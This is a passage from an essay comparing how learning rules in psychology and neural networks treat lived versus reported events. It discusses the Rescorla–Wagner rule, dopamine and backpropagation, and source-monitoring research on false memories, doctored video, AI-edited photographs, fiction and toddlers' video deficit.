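Psychologists have a precise candidate for the general rule, which came from a surprising experimental result. Leon Kamin trained rats with one cue until they fully expected the outcome that followed it, then presented a second cue together with the first. Although the outcome followed every time, the rats learned nothing new about the second cue, because they already expected the outcome and had no prediction error to correct. This result, called blocking, counts against the early associationists' assumption that repeated pairing is enough for learning.

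In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into a formula, which *How common is a common error term?* gives as

$$\Delta V = \alpha\beta(\lambda - \Sigma V)$$

$V$ is the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome, and $\Delta V$ is its change on one trial. $\alpha$ is the learning rate for the cue, and $\beta$ is the learning rate for the outcome. $\lambda$ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, usually 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. $\Sigma V$ is the total strength of all the cues present, which represents what the learner expected.

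Suppose a single cue has $\alpha\beta = 0.2$ and the outcome always follows it, so that $\lambda = 1$. On the first trial, $V$ rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0), to 0.2. On the second, it rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.16, to 0.36. On the third, it rises by 0.128, to 0.488. Each step is smaller than the last because the outcome is less surprising.

The formula does not represent whether the learner lived through an event or heard about it. Three sour berries and three reports of sour berries would both take $V$ to 0.488 if the rates and $\lambda$ are the same, which is a large assumption. If reports had a rate of 0.05, three of them would take $V$ only to about 0.14. It is also unclear what counts as the outcome when someone only hears that a berry is sour, since she has not tasted anything sour. The psychologist chooses the cues, outcomes and rates, so the rule allows lived and reported events to be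 treated alike but does not require it.

The resemblance to network training is close. For a network with a single layer of connections, the delta rule changes the weight $w_i$ of input $x_i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t - \textstyle\sum_j w_j x_j)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the target. If each input is 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent, this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule in different letters, with $\eta$ for $\alpha\beta$ and $t$ for $\lambda$. Rescorla himself called the two "virtually identical" in 1988, in a passage that Rothschild quotes. The toy model that read "The stove is hot" also fits the pattern. Its score for "hot" rose by 0.5, which is the gap between 1, for what occurred, and the 0.5 that it had predicted.

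The Rescorla–Wagner rule is far from a complete theory, even of conditioning. Dudhabhate and Costa (*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 2026) point out that the rule does not account for time within a trial. It also fails to explain why animals learn more slowly about a cue they have often met without consequence.

### Learning that a speaker is unreliable

A learning rule with no term for source can still produce a learner that takes account of source, as a small example shows. Suppose a learner keeps hearing a certain kind of claim, say that a shop has fresh bread. The learner finds that the claim is true when it comes alone and false when it comes with a second cue, the voice of an unreliable speaker. If the two kinds of trial alternate and the learning rate is 0.2, the first six trials go as follows.

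| Trial | Cues present | Outcome | V of claim | V of speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim | Confirmed | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | Claim and speaker | Not confirmed | 0.160 | −0.040 |
| 3 | Claim | Confirmed | 0.328 | −0.040 |
| 4 | Claim and speaker | Not confirmed | 0.270 | −0.098 |
| 5 | Claim | Confirmed | 0.416 | −0.098 |
| 6 | Claim and speaker | Not confirmed | 0.353 | −0.161 |

On trial 2, the learner expects 0.2 and gets 0, so both cues present lose 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Over many trials, the claim's value approaches 1 and the speaker's approaches −1. The learner then fully expects the outcome when the claim appears alone, but not when it comes from this speaker. It now treats the same words differently depending on who says them, though it has used the same formula throughout.

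Psychologists call this design conditioned inhibition. In the standard version, described in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, a second cue signals that an expected reward will not come. This cue's value can become negative because the formula adds up the values of all the cues present. A cue presented alone can only move between 0 and λ, as *The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Inhibitory Learning from Reward Omission* explains. According to *Inhibitory Learning with Bidirectional Outcomes*, psychologists also apply the rule to people's judgements about causes, where cues that predict an outcome's absence have negative strength.

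The result requires that the learner can recognise the speaker from the input and that outcomes differ between speakers. If the learner could not tell the voices apart, it would see half of all claims prove true, and the strength of the claim would hover around 0.5 for every speaker. If the unreliable speaker were right half the time, his value would settle near −0.5 instead of −1. For a text-only language model, a byline or writing style could identify the speaker, but the "outcome" is only what the text goes on to say. Such a model could learn whom later writers contradict, which is not quite the same as learning who was wrong. Whether source labels in the training data help real models do this is an empirical question.

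People seem to learn whom to follow in roughly this way. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, used a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule that treats other people's choices as one more feature with an adjustable weight. In their first experiment, 285 participants chose between coloured squares for rewards after seeing what others had chosen. The majority picked the better square for some participants, and the minority did for others. Everyone then chose between two new colours that were equally likely to give a reward. On the first of these choices, 92% of the people who had found the majority right followed it, compared with 30% of those who had found it wrong. The pattern recurred when participants saw other people's average winnings instead of their choices.

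This experiment supports the view that one mechanism handles both social and non-social cues. But participants saw other people's choices rather than statements, and they could always check those choices against their own rewards. The model also allows for some initial preference for the majority, which is compatible with something like Reid's principle of credulity, though adults may have acquired this preference long before the experiment. *Social learning through associative processes* (Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2019) likewise combines ordinary associative learning with genetic predispositions that give signals from other individuals an important role.

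However, the rule is a poor model of how a careful person weighs witnesses. Suppose two friends have each been right so often that each one's word has a value of 1. If both say that the bridge has closed, the rule adds their values to give a prediction of 2. The bridge has closed, which counts as 1, so the error is −1 and each friend's value falls by 0.2, even though both were right. Animals do show this effect, known as overexpectation, with ordinary cues and rewards, but a sensible person would hardly trust two honest friends less for agreeing.

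The example of the unreliable speaker supports the earlier point that the learning reading does not entail the record reading. It also counts against critics who argue that because a network's training objective has no term for source, the network cannot distinguish a witness from a novelist.

A learner can also be sensitive to the speaker without keeping a record of its sources. It could not work out from a value of 0.488 which three events produced that value, or whether it had tasted the berries or heard about them. To recall this, it would have to learn to predict the source itself, so that thinking of the berries brought to mind the person who mentioned them. It could learn to do this by the same rule. A language model gets some practice at predicting sources whenever the next words in its training text are an attribution.

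### Sutton's objection and the evidence from brains

All this assumes that animals and people learn from targets. Sutton denied this in his interview with Patel, saying that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature". He argued that animals see one thing follow another, or act and experience the consequences, but do not receive examples of what they should do. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone's movements to copy. According to Sutton, psychologists recognise basic animal processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but none for imitation.

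Rothschild concedes that animals don't find labelled training sets in nature, but replies that they may construct the labels from experience, as temporal-difference learning constructs them from a game of chess. One source of support is predictive processing, a theory associated with the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy. It holds that the brain continuously predicts its own sensory input and corrects itself when a prediction fails. When a person lifts a milk carton she believes is full and it flies upwards, that experience serves as the label and corrects her without a teacher.

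Predictive processing may be the most direct theoretical support for the learning reading, because printed pages are also sensory input. A reader who expects "hot" and sees "cold" makes the same general kind of error as the person with the carton. But the error first corrects an expectation about words. Like the pupil who reads about volcanoes, she may learn something about stoves only because she has met hot things before, so the theory does not support premise 4. Rothschild also grants that the theory is controversial.

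Sutton could accept much of this, since he regards prediction as a basic form of learning. He complains that the next token is an action for a language model, not an event. This describes a model well when it is writing, but it fits pretraining less well, because the text is already fixed and the model's guess has no effect on it. Sutton makes this point himself when he denies that such a model has a goal: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." Tokens that arrive this way sound more like events than actions. This criticism doesn't affect his objection that the model learns only about what people write, not what the world does.

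The evidence is better for Rothschild's other source of support, dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the activity of dopamine neurons in macaques with δ, the error term in temporal-difference learning. As Dudhabhate and Costa recount, between 55 and 80% of the recorded neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and their firing did not change when a fully expected reward came. In these cases δ is positive, negative and zero, respectively. Later experiments tested whether dopamine activity causes learning. When researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, the rats learned about the cue that they would otherwise have ignored.

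Later findings do not fit the simple account. Many dopamine neurons do not follow the pattern, and some respond when one reward replaces another of similar value. Dopamine also contributes to learning when there is no reward, which an error about value cannot explain. Dudhabhate and Costa describe one proposal that could account for this, in which dopamine signals errors about many features of the world, including value. That would suit learning from books better, because most sentences bring no reward. However, none of these findings comes from comparing an animal that experiences an event with one that hears about it. They support the idea that brains learn by correcting errors, which is part of premise 5, but provide very little evidence about whether a report produces the same correction as the event.

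### Whether brains could use backpropagation

The delta rule is enough for a network in which every connection leads straight to the output. In a deep network, most connections affect the output only through others, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed to an error. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation, the standard solution in AI, starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers to calculate each connection's share.

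The right correction for an early connection depends on the strength and sign of later ones. For example, if an input of 1 passes through a connection of strength $w_1 = 0.5$ and then one of strength $w_2 = 0.4$, the output is 0.2. If the target is 1, the error is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, backpropagation raises $w_1$ by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.032, where the 0.4 is $w_2$. If $w_2$ were −0.4 instead, the output would again be too low, but $w_1$ would have to go down rather than up.

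A computer can easily look up this information. In a brain, a synapse (a connection between neurons) would need some way to get it, and the usual mathematical scheme requires return pathways that mirror the forward ones. This is a main reason why *Local processors* and many other works call backpropagation biologically implausible, an objection Francis Crick raised earlier. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) adds that backpropagation must finish its forward calculation before starting the backward one, and must store the whole network's activity in the meantime. Brains have no obvious way to pause and store their activity like this.

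Some theorists think that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, could approximate the result of backpropagation by other means. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, built a model with separate populations of neurons for representations and for errors, and based its wiring between areas on the visual cortex of macaques. Both populations run all the time, so the model needs no separate backward phase. It still behaves much like backpropagation and learns across many areas, though this shows only that brains could learn this way. The researchers also stress that predictive coding, the usual mathematical version of predictive processing, passes errors between layers in a way closely related to backpropagation. If so, predictive processing and backpropagation are less opposed than they seem.

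The most direct evidence comes from an MIT experiment published in *Nature* in February 2026. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe it in an earlier version of the paper, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. Nobody knows which neurons a given skill depends on, so the researchers chose the neurons themselves. In each of six mice, they linked two groups of four or five neurons to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target angle that earned a reward, and activity in the other turned it away. As the mice learned to produce the right activity, the researchers recorded signals in the neurons' dendrites, the branches where feedback was thought to arrive.

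The two groups received opposite signals, whereas a single message of success or failure broadcast across the brain should have given both the same one. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dendrites, the signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, Mark Harnett, who led the team, calls this the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

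The finding weakens one old argument against the comparison, that brains could never deliver such precise feedback, but it does not yet show that brains use backpropagation. The dendritic signals followed changes in the error, whereas classical backpropagation would require them to follow the error itself. They were also faint. A computer using them could predict success or failure correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Francioni and colleagues also leave open how much the signals alter synapses and how much they are part of the brain's moment-to-moment activity.

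*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* concludes that no biologically plausible method yet matches backpropagation for scale and generality. The claim that networks and brains learn by the same mechanism therefore goes well beyond the evidence. The weaker claim, that both correct errors through graded changes to individual connections, has more support than it did a few years ago. Neither claim settles whether brains learn from lived and reported events in the same way, since a brain with a quite different algorithm might still apply it equally to both.

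### Forgetting, replay and fast and slow memory

Error correction has the well-known drawback that new learning can disrupt earlier learning, and this happens even with the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Suppose a learner meets robins, which fly, and represents each with two cues, "bird" and "robin". After enough examples, both cues have a value of 0.5 and the learner fully expects robins to fly. It then meets only penguins. The corrections lower "bird" from 0.5 to 0.25 and "penguin" from 0 to −0.25, so the learner no longer expects penguins to fly. But its expectation for robins has also dropped to 0.75, although no robin has ever failed to fly. If robins and penguins had alternated, the values would have settled at about 0.33 for "bird", 0.67 for "robin" and −0.33 for "penguin", and the learner would have had the right expectation for both.

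In large networks, this interference can wipe out earlier learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Something similar can happen in people. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, 207 participants learned to sort pictures of bugs by a simple rule with two exceptions, and researchers trained a network on each participant's exact sequence of trials. When exceptions were common early and then disappeared, only 19% of people were using the rule with its exceptions at the final test, compared with 44% of those who saw a steady mixture. The figures for networks were 29% and 41%. Both people and networks seem to have overwritten what they learned early, although the researchers assume that brains do not use gradient descent.

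Still, people who take up Spanish do not usually lose their French as thoroughly as a network might. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an influential explanation, which is that the brain has two memory systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores single episodes, while the cortex learns slowly from many examples. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays old episodes among recent ones, so the cortex gets examples of robins and penguins mixed together even if the person encountered them separately. AI researchers have borrowed this idea for some game-playing systems, which store past moves and train on random samples of them.

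The hippocampus and cortex may divide the work less neatly than this. The model in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* draws on recent experiments in which signals from the cortex instruct learning in the hippocampus, so each region appears to guide learning in the other. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting in neural networks is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop that resets little-used parts of a network during training. Its best-known tests concern a different problem, in which a network trained for a long time loses the ability to learn anything new, so his claim about forgetting goes beyond what they show.

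For the comparison with people, the two memory systems matter more than the details of backpropagation. A stored episode can include who was speaking and where, which is the information people lack according to the record reading. A language model's parameters resemble the slow system. Its context is something like a fast system, since it can hold a claim along with the name of the person who made it, but in normal use nothing replays the context into the parameters. On the two-system theory, people may still remember who told them yesterday that a bridge had closed, but after twenty years of knowing that Paris is the capital of France, they may have only the fact itself, stored in the cortex.

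## Memory experiments on seeing, hearing about and imagining an event

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out an influential psychological theory called the source monitoring framework. According to the theory, a memory of an event may include a face, a room and a tone of voice, but it does not include a label for whether the person saw the event, heard about it or only imagined it. People infer the source from what the memory does contain, much as archaeologists date unmarked pots from their clay and glazes, and they often get it right. So although the theory holds that memories lack source labels, it does not imply the record reading, that learners keep no usable record of their sources.

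### How people work out where a memory came from

People judge where a memory came from by what they recall. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, explain that memories of perceived events tend to include more perceptual detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to include more traces of the mental work of imagining. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and who will probably conclude that she heard it on the radio.

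Suppose Anna remembers a tree lying across a blue car in her street, but is not sure whether she saw it or a neighbour told her about it. Her memory includes details such as the colour of the car and the angle of the trunk. She compares these with what she expects from each source. Memories of things she has seen usually include colours and positions, while memories of things she was told include the speaker's words or voice. She then chooses the source that fits better, normally in an instant and without noticing that she has made a judgement. Because the picture is vivid, she believes she saw the tree.

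If the answer matters, perhaps because an insurer wants a witness, Anna may check her memory more slowly. She recalls that the storm came on a Tuesday, that she was in another city until Thursday, and that the tree was gone by then. She concludes that the neighbour must have told her. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, a person rejects a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party after remembering that Frank was out of town.

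This method can be reliable and still produce many errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the events Anna has seen come back vividly, compared with 20% of those she has only heard about. The rule "vivid means seen" then gives the right answer four times out of five for both kinds. But if the neighbour is a gifted storyteller and 60% of his stories come back vividly, the same rule will make Anna think she saw 60% of the events he described, though she is still right about 80% of the events she did see. Johnson and Mitchell call it a basic tenet of the framework that correct and incorrect attributions arise from the same mechanisms.

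Experiments support this account. In a 1988 study that Garrison and colleagues describe, people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to say later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own. Imagining the speaker's voice removed one difference they could have used to tell imagined words from heard ones.

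People also mistake their own inferences for things they perceived. Johnson and Mitchell recount that after hearing "thread", "haystack" and "sharp", people may remember hearing "needle". After a sentence about a man who dropped a delicate glass pitcher, people often remember hearing that he broke it. In a 1981 experiment, William Brewer and James Treyens had people wait briefly in an office. Many later remembered seeing books, though there were none in the office, and did not remember a skull that was there.

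The people in the office experiment had been in the room themselves, but some of what they remembered came from their expectations about offices. This is a problem for critics who think that living through an event gives a person a secure record of it. However, the experiment gives little support to the claim of no separation, because the false memories of books came from neither a description nor a picture.

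### Film that never existed

In October 1992, an El Al Boeing 747 crashed into apartment buildings in Amsterdam. No television film of the crash itself exists. Crombag, Wagenaar and van Koppen asked people about it for *Crashing memories and the problem of 'source monitoring'* (1996). More than 60% said they had seen the crash on television, and the researchers also got people to report particular details. They concluded that it is fairly easy to make reasonably intelligent adults believe they have witnessed something they have only heard about.

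The framework offers a plausible explanation. People had heard about the crash and could easily picture the plane hitting the building. They also knew that television usually shows whatever film there is of a disaster. A vivid image and a likely source would together be enough for people to judge quickly that they had seen film of the crash.

Jelicic, Smeets and colleagues (2006) found the same thing when they asked about the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, whom a gunman killed in 2002. In *Assassination of a controversial politician*, they asked 83 undergraduates whether they had seen video footage of the assassination. There was no such footage, but 63% of the students said they had seen it, and 23% could describe details of it. Those who "remembered" the footage also scored higher on a measure of fantasy proneness, the tendency to become absorbed in daydreams and imagination.

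The participants in Amsterdam said they had seen the crash on television, not from the street. Television film and other people's reports are both mediated content, and someone who confuses a newspaper story with a news film may still be quite clear that she was not there. This limits how well these figures support an argument that defenders of the comparison could make, that people cannot tell what they saw from what they heard.

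People can also say yes to such a question without remembering a film. In *What's behind crashing memories?*, Smeets, Telgen and colleagues (2009) asked 88 people the Fortuyn question and then interviewed them thoroughly. Two-thirds said they had seen the footage, but fewer than 10% reported details they could not have seen. On average, people gave their highest ratings to the plausibility of having seen the images, lower ratings to their belief that they had, and the lowest to remembering them.

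Smeets and colleagues then told the participants that the footage did not exist. Of those who had said yes, 81% explained that they had not fully understood the question, and another 10% said they truly remembered the images. About two-thirds of the 88 participants, or 59 people, had said yes, so the 10% was only about six people. The 81% may be too high, because people who have just learned of a mistake have a motive to blame the question. Still, the finding that few participants gave impossible details does not depend on these explanations.

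The details that 23% of Jelicic and colleagues' students gave also do not always show a false memory, because a description of a car park or an ambulance could come from real news film shot after the killing.

The wording of the question strongly affects how many people report seeing the footage. "Footage of the assassination" could mean film of the shooting itself or film of the scene afterwards. *'Of course I remember seeing that film'* (2006) reports an experiment that gave 120 people different versions of the Fortuyn question. When the question was ambiguous, 63% said they had seen the footage, compared with 30% when it was specific, whether highly or only slightly suggestive, and 27% when it was neutral. Clearer wording therefore cut false reports by more than half but did not eliminate them.

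Patihis and Loftus, in *Crashing Memory 2.0* (2015), asked adults about an event from their childhood, the plane crash in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001. No film of that crash exists, but in a computer questionnaire 33% indicated that they remembered footage of it and gave at least one false detail. In a more searching face-to-face interview, only 13% described a detailed false memory. People who had earlier received a suggestion about the footage were more likely to report it in the interview.

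Some people clearly do remember a film they never saw, but they are a much smaller group than the 60%. Many of the rest misunderstood the question. Others may have reasoned that the film must have been on television and that they must have seen it. A person who reasons like this has no false memory, but she evidently has no record from which she could tell that she never saw the film. Her answer gives the record reading some support, at least for different kinds of mediated content.

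### Error rates and ordinary accuracy

Even if everyone who said yes had been sincere and had understood the question, researchers could not tell from a 60% error rate alone how well people know where their memories came from. They would also have to ask about events people did see. Anna said "I saw it" about 60% of the events her neighbour had only told her about and 80% of the events she really had seen, so her answers contained some information about the source. If she had said it about only 60% of the events she had seen, her answers would have contained none, though her error rate on the stories would have been the same.

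Garrison and colleagues made such a comparison between perceived and imagined words. Their 45 participants studied familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy" and "Bacon and Eggs". Sometimes they saw or heard the whole pair, and sometimes they got only the first word and had to supply the second. They then either said the pair aloud or repeated it silently. After each block of 24 pairs, they saw or heard the first words again, mixed with some new ones. For each word, they said whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it or never met it in the experiment.

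People recognised the old pairs well. Their recognition score, the proportion of old items they recognised minus the proportion of new items they wrongly called old, was 89.8% for pairs they had completed themselves and 82.8% for pairs they had perceived whole. Twelve of the 45 people made no errors in at least one of the experiment's conditions. When people got the source wrong, they were more likely to mistake an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse.

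The errors fit the framework. People found it harder to identify the words they had imagined when the pairs came through headphones than when they appeared on a screen, presumably because silent speech is more like a voice than like print. People identified the source more accurately when they said the pair aloud. Garrison and colleagues suggest that saying a word one has just thought of takes more planning than repeating one that has just been presented, and that the extra planning leaves more evidence behind.

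This test was easy in some ways, because it came straight after each block and having to think of a word is a distinctive experience. It therefore probably overstates how well people do in ordinary life, while a misleading question about a non-existent film understates it. Neither task measures how often a person correctly says, a year later, whether she saw a fallen tree or heard about it.

Brain damage can disrupt people's ability to judge where a memory came from, which also suggests that healthy people keep a usable record of sources. According to Johnson and Mitchell, the hippocampus plays a central part in binding together the features of an event, and later judgements about its source depend on this binding. Damage to frontal regions can cause hallucinations, delusions and confabulation, in which patients sincerely report things that never happened. Children and older adults have more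 trouble identifying sources than young adults, especially when the sources are similar.

The same evidence bears on the learning reading, that both kinds of content change people in the same way. For people to tell seen events from described ones by the features of their memories, the two must leave somewhat different traces. But a single learning rule could still produce both kinds of trace.

### Doctored videos of one's own actions

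The studies of non-existent film footage mostly concern people confusing one record with another. Experiments with doctored video bear more directly on the distinction in the claim of no separation, because they test whether a recording can give people a memory of something they supposedly did themselves.

Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, filmed 20 people as each copied 26 simple actions, such as clapping or saluting, from a researcher across the table. After each participant left, the researcher filmed himself performing two more actions. He combined these clips with footage of the participant watching him, so that the participant seemed to have seen the extra actions and, by implication, to have copied them. Two days later, the participant watched a three-minute video that included the two fake actions, two real actions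 under study, and eight other real ones.

Participants then rated how strongly they remembered performing various actions and how strongly they believed they had performed them, on a scale up to 8. About four hours later, the researchers told them which clips were fake and asked them to rate the actions again. The average ratings were as follows.

| Action | Belief before being told | Belief after | Memory before being told | Memory after |
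|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performed | 7.15 | 6.48 | 7.30 | 6.48 |
| Fake | 5.93 | 2.63 | 5.78 | 3.73 |
| Neither performed nor suggested | 2.20 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 2.55 |

Before the participants learned about the trick, their ratings for the fake actions were much closer to their ratings for real actions than for actions nobody had suggested. Afterward, their belief in the fake actions fell to about the level for actions that had never come up. Their memory ratings also fell, but not as far. For a quarter of the fake actions, people now rated their memory at least three points higher than their belief, compared with about 4% of the other actions.

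Psychologists call these "nonbelieved memories", and they also occur outside the laboratory. The psychologist Jean Piaget vividly remembered an attempt to kidnap him as an infant. Thirteen years after the supposed crime, he learned that his nanny had made it up, but he could still "remember" it. In an earlier survey that Clark and colleagues cite, nearly a quarter of 1,593 undergraduates reported remembering an event they no longer believed had happened.

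This experiment gives the record reading the strongest support of any described here, because a recording led people to report memories of their own actions. It had only 20 participants, 18 of them women, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Video is also normally excellent evidence, so a person who sees herself on film being shown how to salute has good reason to believe that she then saluted, whatever she remembers. This can account for many of the high belief ratings, but it explains less well why some of the memory ratings stayed high once that reason was gone.

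People rated the performed actions higher than the fake ones even before anyone mentioned the trick, so the video had not erased the difference. But it is unclear how well they would have done unaided, because the real actions in the table also appeared in the video.

The participants could not work out by themselves which actions were fake, but once a researcher told them, most of their belief that they had performed those actions disappeared within minutes. They still had the image but attributed it to a different source. This is what the framework's slower kind of checking would do, and it relied on testimony, which outweighed what felt like a memory of their own actions. Clark and colleagues suggest that belief may serve as a cue to whether an image is a memory. However, they also found some nonbelieved memories before the debriefing, which may mean that memories can form without belief.

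### Pictures that AI has edited

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested whether an edited picture can change what people remember of the original. They showed 200 people 24 photographs for about five seconds each. After playing Pac-Man for two minutes, the participants saw a second set. One group saw the same photographs again. The other groups saw sets in which the researchers had used AI to edit half of the photographs, turn all of them into five-second videos, or do both. The edits included removing a smile from a bride's face and adding a military vehicle to a street. Everyone then answered questions about details in the original photographs, with the option of saying they were unsure.

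The answers about the 12 pictures that the researchers had chosen for editing came out like this:

| Second set | False answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% | 66.2% |
| Videos of the original photographs | 23.7% | 58.2% |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 53.9% |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 43.8% |

Videos of edited photographs led to 2.05 times as many false answers as the originals. People in that group were also more confident in their false answers, averaging 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5. The groups did not differ significantly on the 12 pictures that the researchers left unedited, so the effect does not seem to reflect worse memory in general.

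The control group, who saw the same photographs twice within a few minutes, still got nearly a fifth of the details wrong. Excluding "unsure" answers, they were right about 78% of the time, compared with about 53% in the group that saw videos of edited photographs. The 53% figure is close to what guessing would produce. People who relied entirely on the edited pictures would have been wrong nearly every time, because those pictures contradicted the originals. The video group as a whole must therefore have been drawing on some memory of the originals, making some guesses, or both.

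Some of the false answers may come from filling a gap in memory rather than from confusing sources. A person who never noticed whether the bride was smiling might answer from the second picture because it is her only information. She would be wrong about the wedding, and wrong to be highly confident, without having confused the two pictures.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that false memories increased even though the second set was labelled as enhanced. Labels therefore do not prevent the effect, but the study did not test whether they reduce it, because every group saw the label. The label also did not specify what had changed.

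None of the participants had been at the wedding, so all of these pictures were mediated content. The experiment shows how easily people merge two similar records they saw minutes apart. A guest who was there would also remember the church, the weather and where she sat, and it is an open question how much an edited photograph would change her memory.

### What people learn from stories

Most of these experiments test memory for particular events or pictures. The defender's favourite examples, such as the Roman Empire and the atom, are general knowledge, and when and where people learned such things matters less. Fiction is a useful test here because readers know from the start not to believe everything in it.

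People can know that a story is an unreliable source of facts while they read it and still come to believe some of its errors. *Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people knew they were reading fiction but later came to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. In 2013, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that people repeated errors from stories when they took a general-knowledge test, even when they had answered the same questions correctly two weeks before reading the stories.

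Such errors arise partly from a useful habit of learning facts from fiction. Most novels are accurate about many things, and someone who reads a story set in Lisbon may correctly learn that the city stands on a river. A reader who rejected everything in fiction would avoid the error about the Atlantic, but wouldn't learn facts like this one either.

Gander and colleagues also mention Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which made many listeners believe that Martians were invading. The case reveals little about memory, because those listeners were mistaken while the programme was on, perhaps because they had missed the introduction. Gander and colleagues think people generally keep fact and fiction apart, since those who regularly confused them would find it hard to act sensibly. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often people succeed.

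Source monitoring cannot fully explain this success. A children's book may contain true facts about bears alongside a bear who talks, so remembering that a claim came from the book is not enough to judge whether it is true. Most adults also know that unicorns are not real without remembering who told them. The memories themselves do not differ much either. When researchers gave people similar stories labelled as fact or as fiction, the labels made little or no difference to how clearly people pictured the events afterwards.

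Gander and colleagues therefore propose three mechanisms for recognizing fiction. People can reason about content, for example concluding that a story with flying broomsticks must be fiction. This is slow and fails when the fiction is realistic. They can also identify the source, for example by recalling that Hogwarts comes from the Harry Potter books and that those books are fiction. This fails if they forget the source or misremember it. The third mechanism is a direct association between an item in memory and the concept of fiction, which people form when they learn about the item. An adult who thinks of Santa Claus knows at once that he is invented, even though a man with a white beard and a red coat could exist.

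On this account, people take information as fact unless they have linked it to fiction, so errors like the one about the Atlantic occur when the link is weak or missing. If this is right, distracting people while they read should weaken the link. Distracting them while they remember should hamper the slow reasoning but leave the link largely unaffected. People's memory for whether something is fictional should also be unrelated to their memory for where they read it. These mechanisms are still mostly hypotheses, and only source monitoring had appeared in earlier research on how people keep fact and fiction apart.

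A link to the concept of fiction seems similar to the label that Johnson and colleagues say memories typically lack. The two theories may still be compatible, because the link marks a thing as invented without specifying who invented it or how the person learned about it. The link also does not separate first-hand experience from mediated content. A child who pretends to be a knight experiences a fiction first-hand, and someone who watches a documentary about knights learns facts through media.

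Such a link could still serve many of the same purposes as a record of sources. A person who remembers that unicorns are invented will not go looking for one, even if she has forgotten where she read about them. So people who forget their sources may still have some guidance on what to trust. Experiments on language models would be needed to find out whether they retain anything comparable.

The record reading is most plausible for facts that people have encountered many times, such as the capital of France. Gander and colleagues note that details of the source can be lost as a memory of an episode turns into general knowledge. But a person does not need to remember a lesson to know that she learned something from other people. Someone who has never been to Antarctica can be certain that everything she knows about its landscape came from books, films and talk. The same kind of reasoning led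 to the conclusion that Frank was out of town on the night of the party. It does not help when a person could have learned something either way, as with the red hat in the childhood photograph.

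## Experiments comparing direct experience with screens, observation and description

Psychologists can also test the learning reading without asking people where their memories came from. They teach groups the same content by different routes, such as a person in the room and a video of that person, and measure what each group learns. A difference in scores does not by itself refute the learning reading, because one route may have carried more information. Equal scores do not prove it either, since different processes can produce the same score. The interpretation of either result therefore depends largely on what the researchers held constant.

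### Young children and the video deficit

In a typical experiment, a researcher shows a two-year-old what to do with some toys. One task used in *2-Year-Olds Learning From 2D Media With and Without Parental Support* (Heimann, Hedendahl and colleagues, 2021) is to put a small figure in a plastic gondola, lean a spoon against it and rock the gondola. The child may only watch at first. About half an hour later she gets the toys, and the researcher counts how many of the actions she copies. Toddlers usually copy fewer actions after seeing them on a screen than after seeing them live, which psychologists call the video deficit.

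Babies do not seem to start out with this deficit. *Effects of screen exposure on young children's cognitive development* (Guellai, Somogyi and colleagues, 2022) reports that six-month-olds copy actions from a video as well as from a live person, but twelve-month-olds need about twice as many demonstrations on video as in person. The deficit then declines with age, though researchers are unsure when, or whether, it disappears completely.

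Surprisingly, younger babies do better in this respect, perhaps because older babies have learned that people on screens behave differently from people in the room. *Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which infants saw a recorded person, who could not respond to them, before a person who tried to interact with them over live video. These infants reacted less to the second person than infants who saw the live video first. Animals similarly learn more slowly about a cue that they have often met without consequence. If this explanation is right, part of the deficit arises because children learn to treat screens as separate from the rest of the world, which would count against the claim of no separation.

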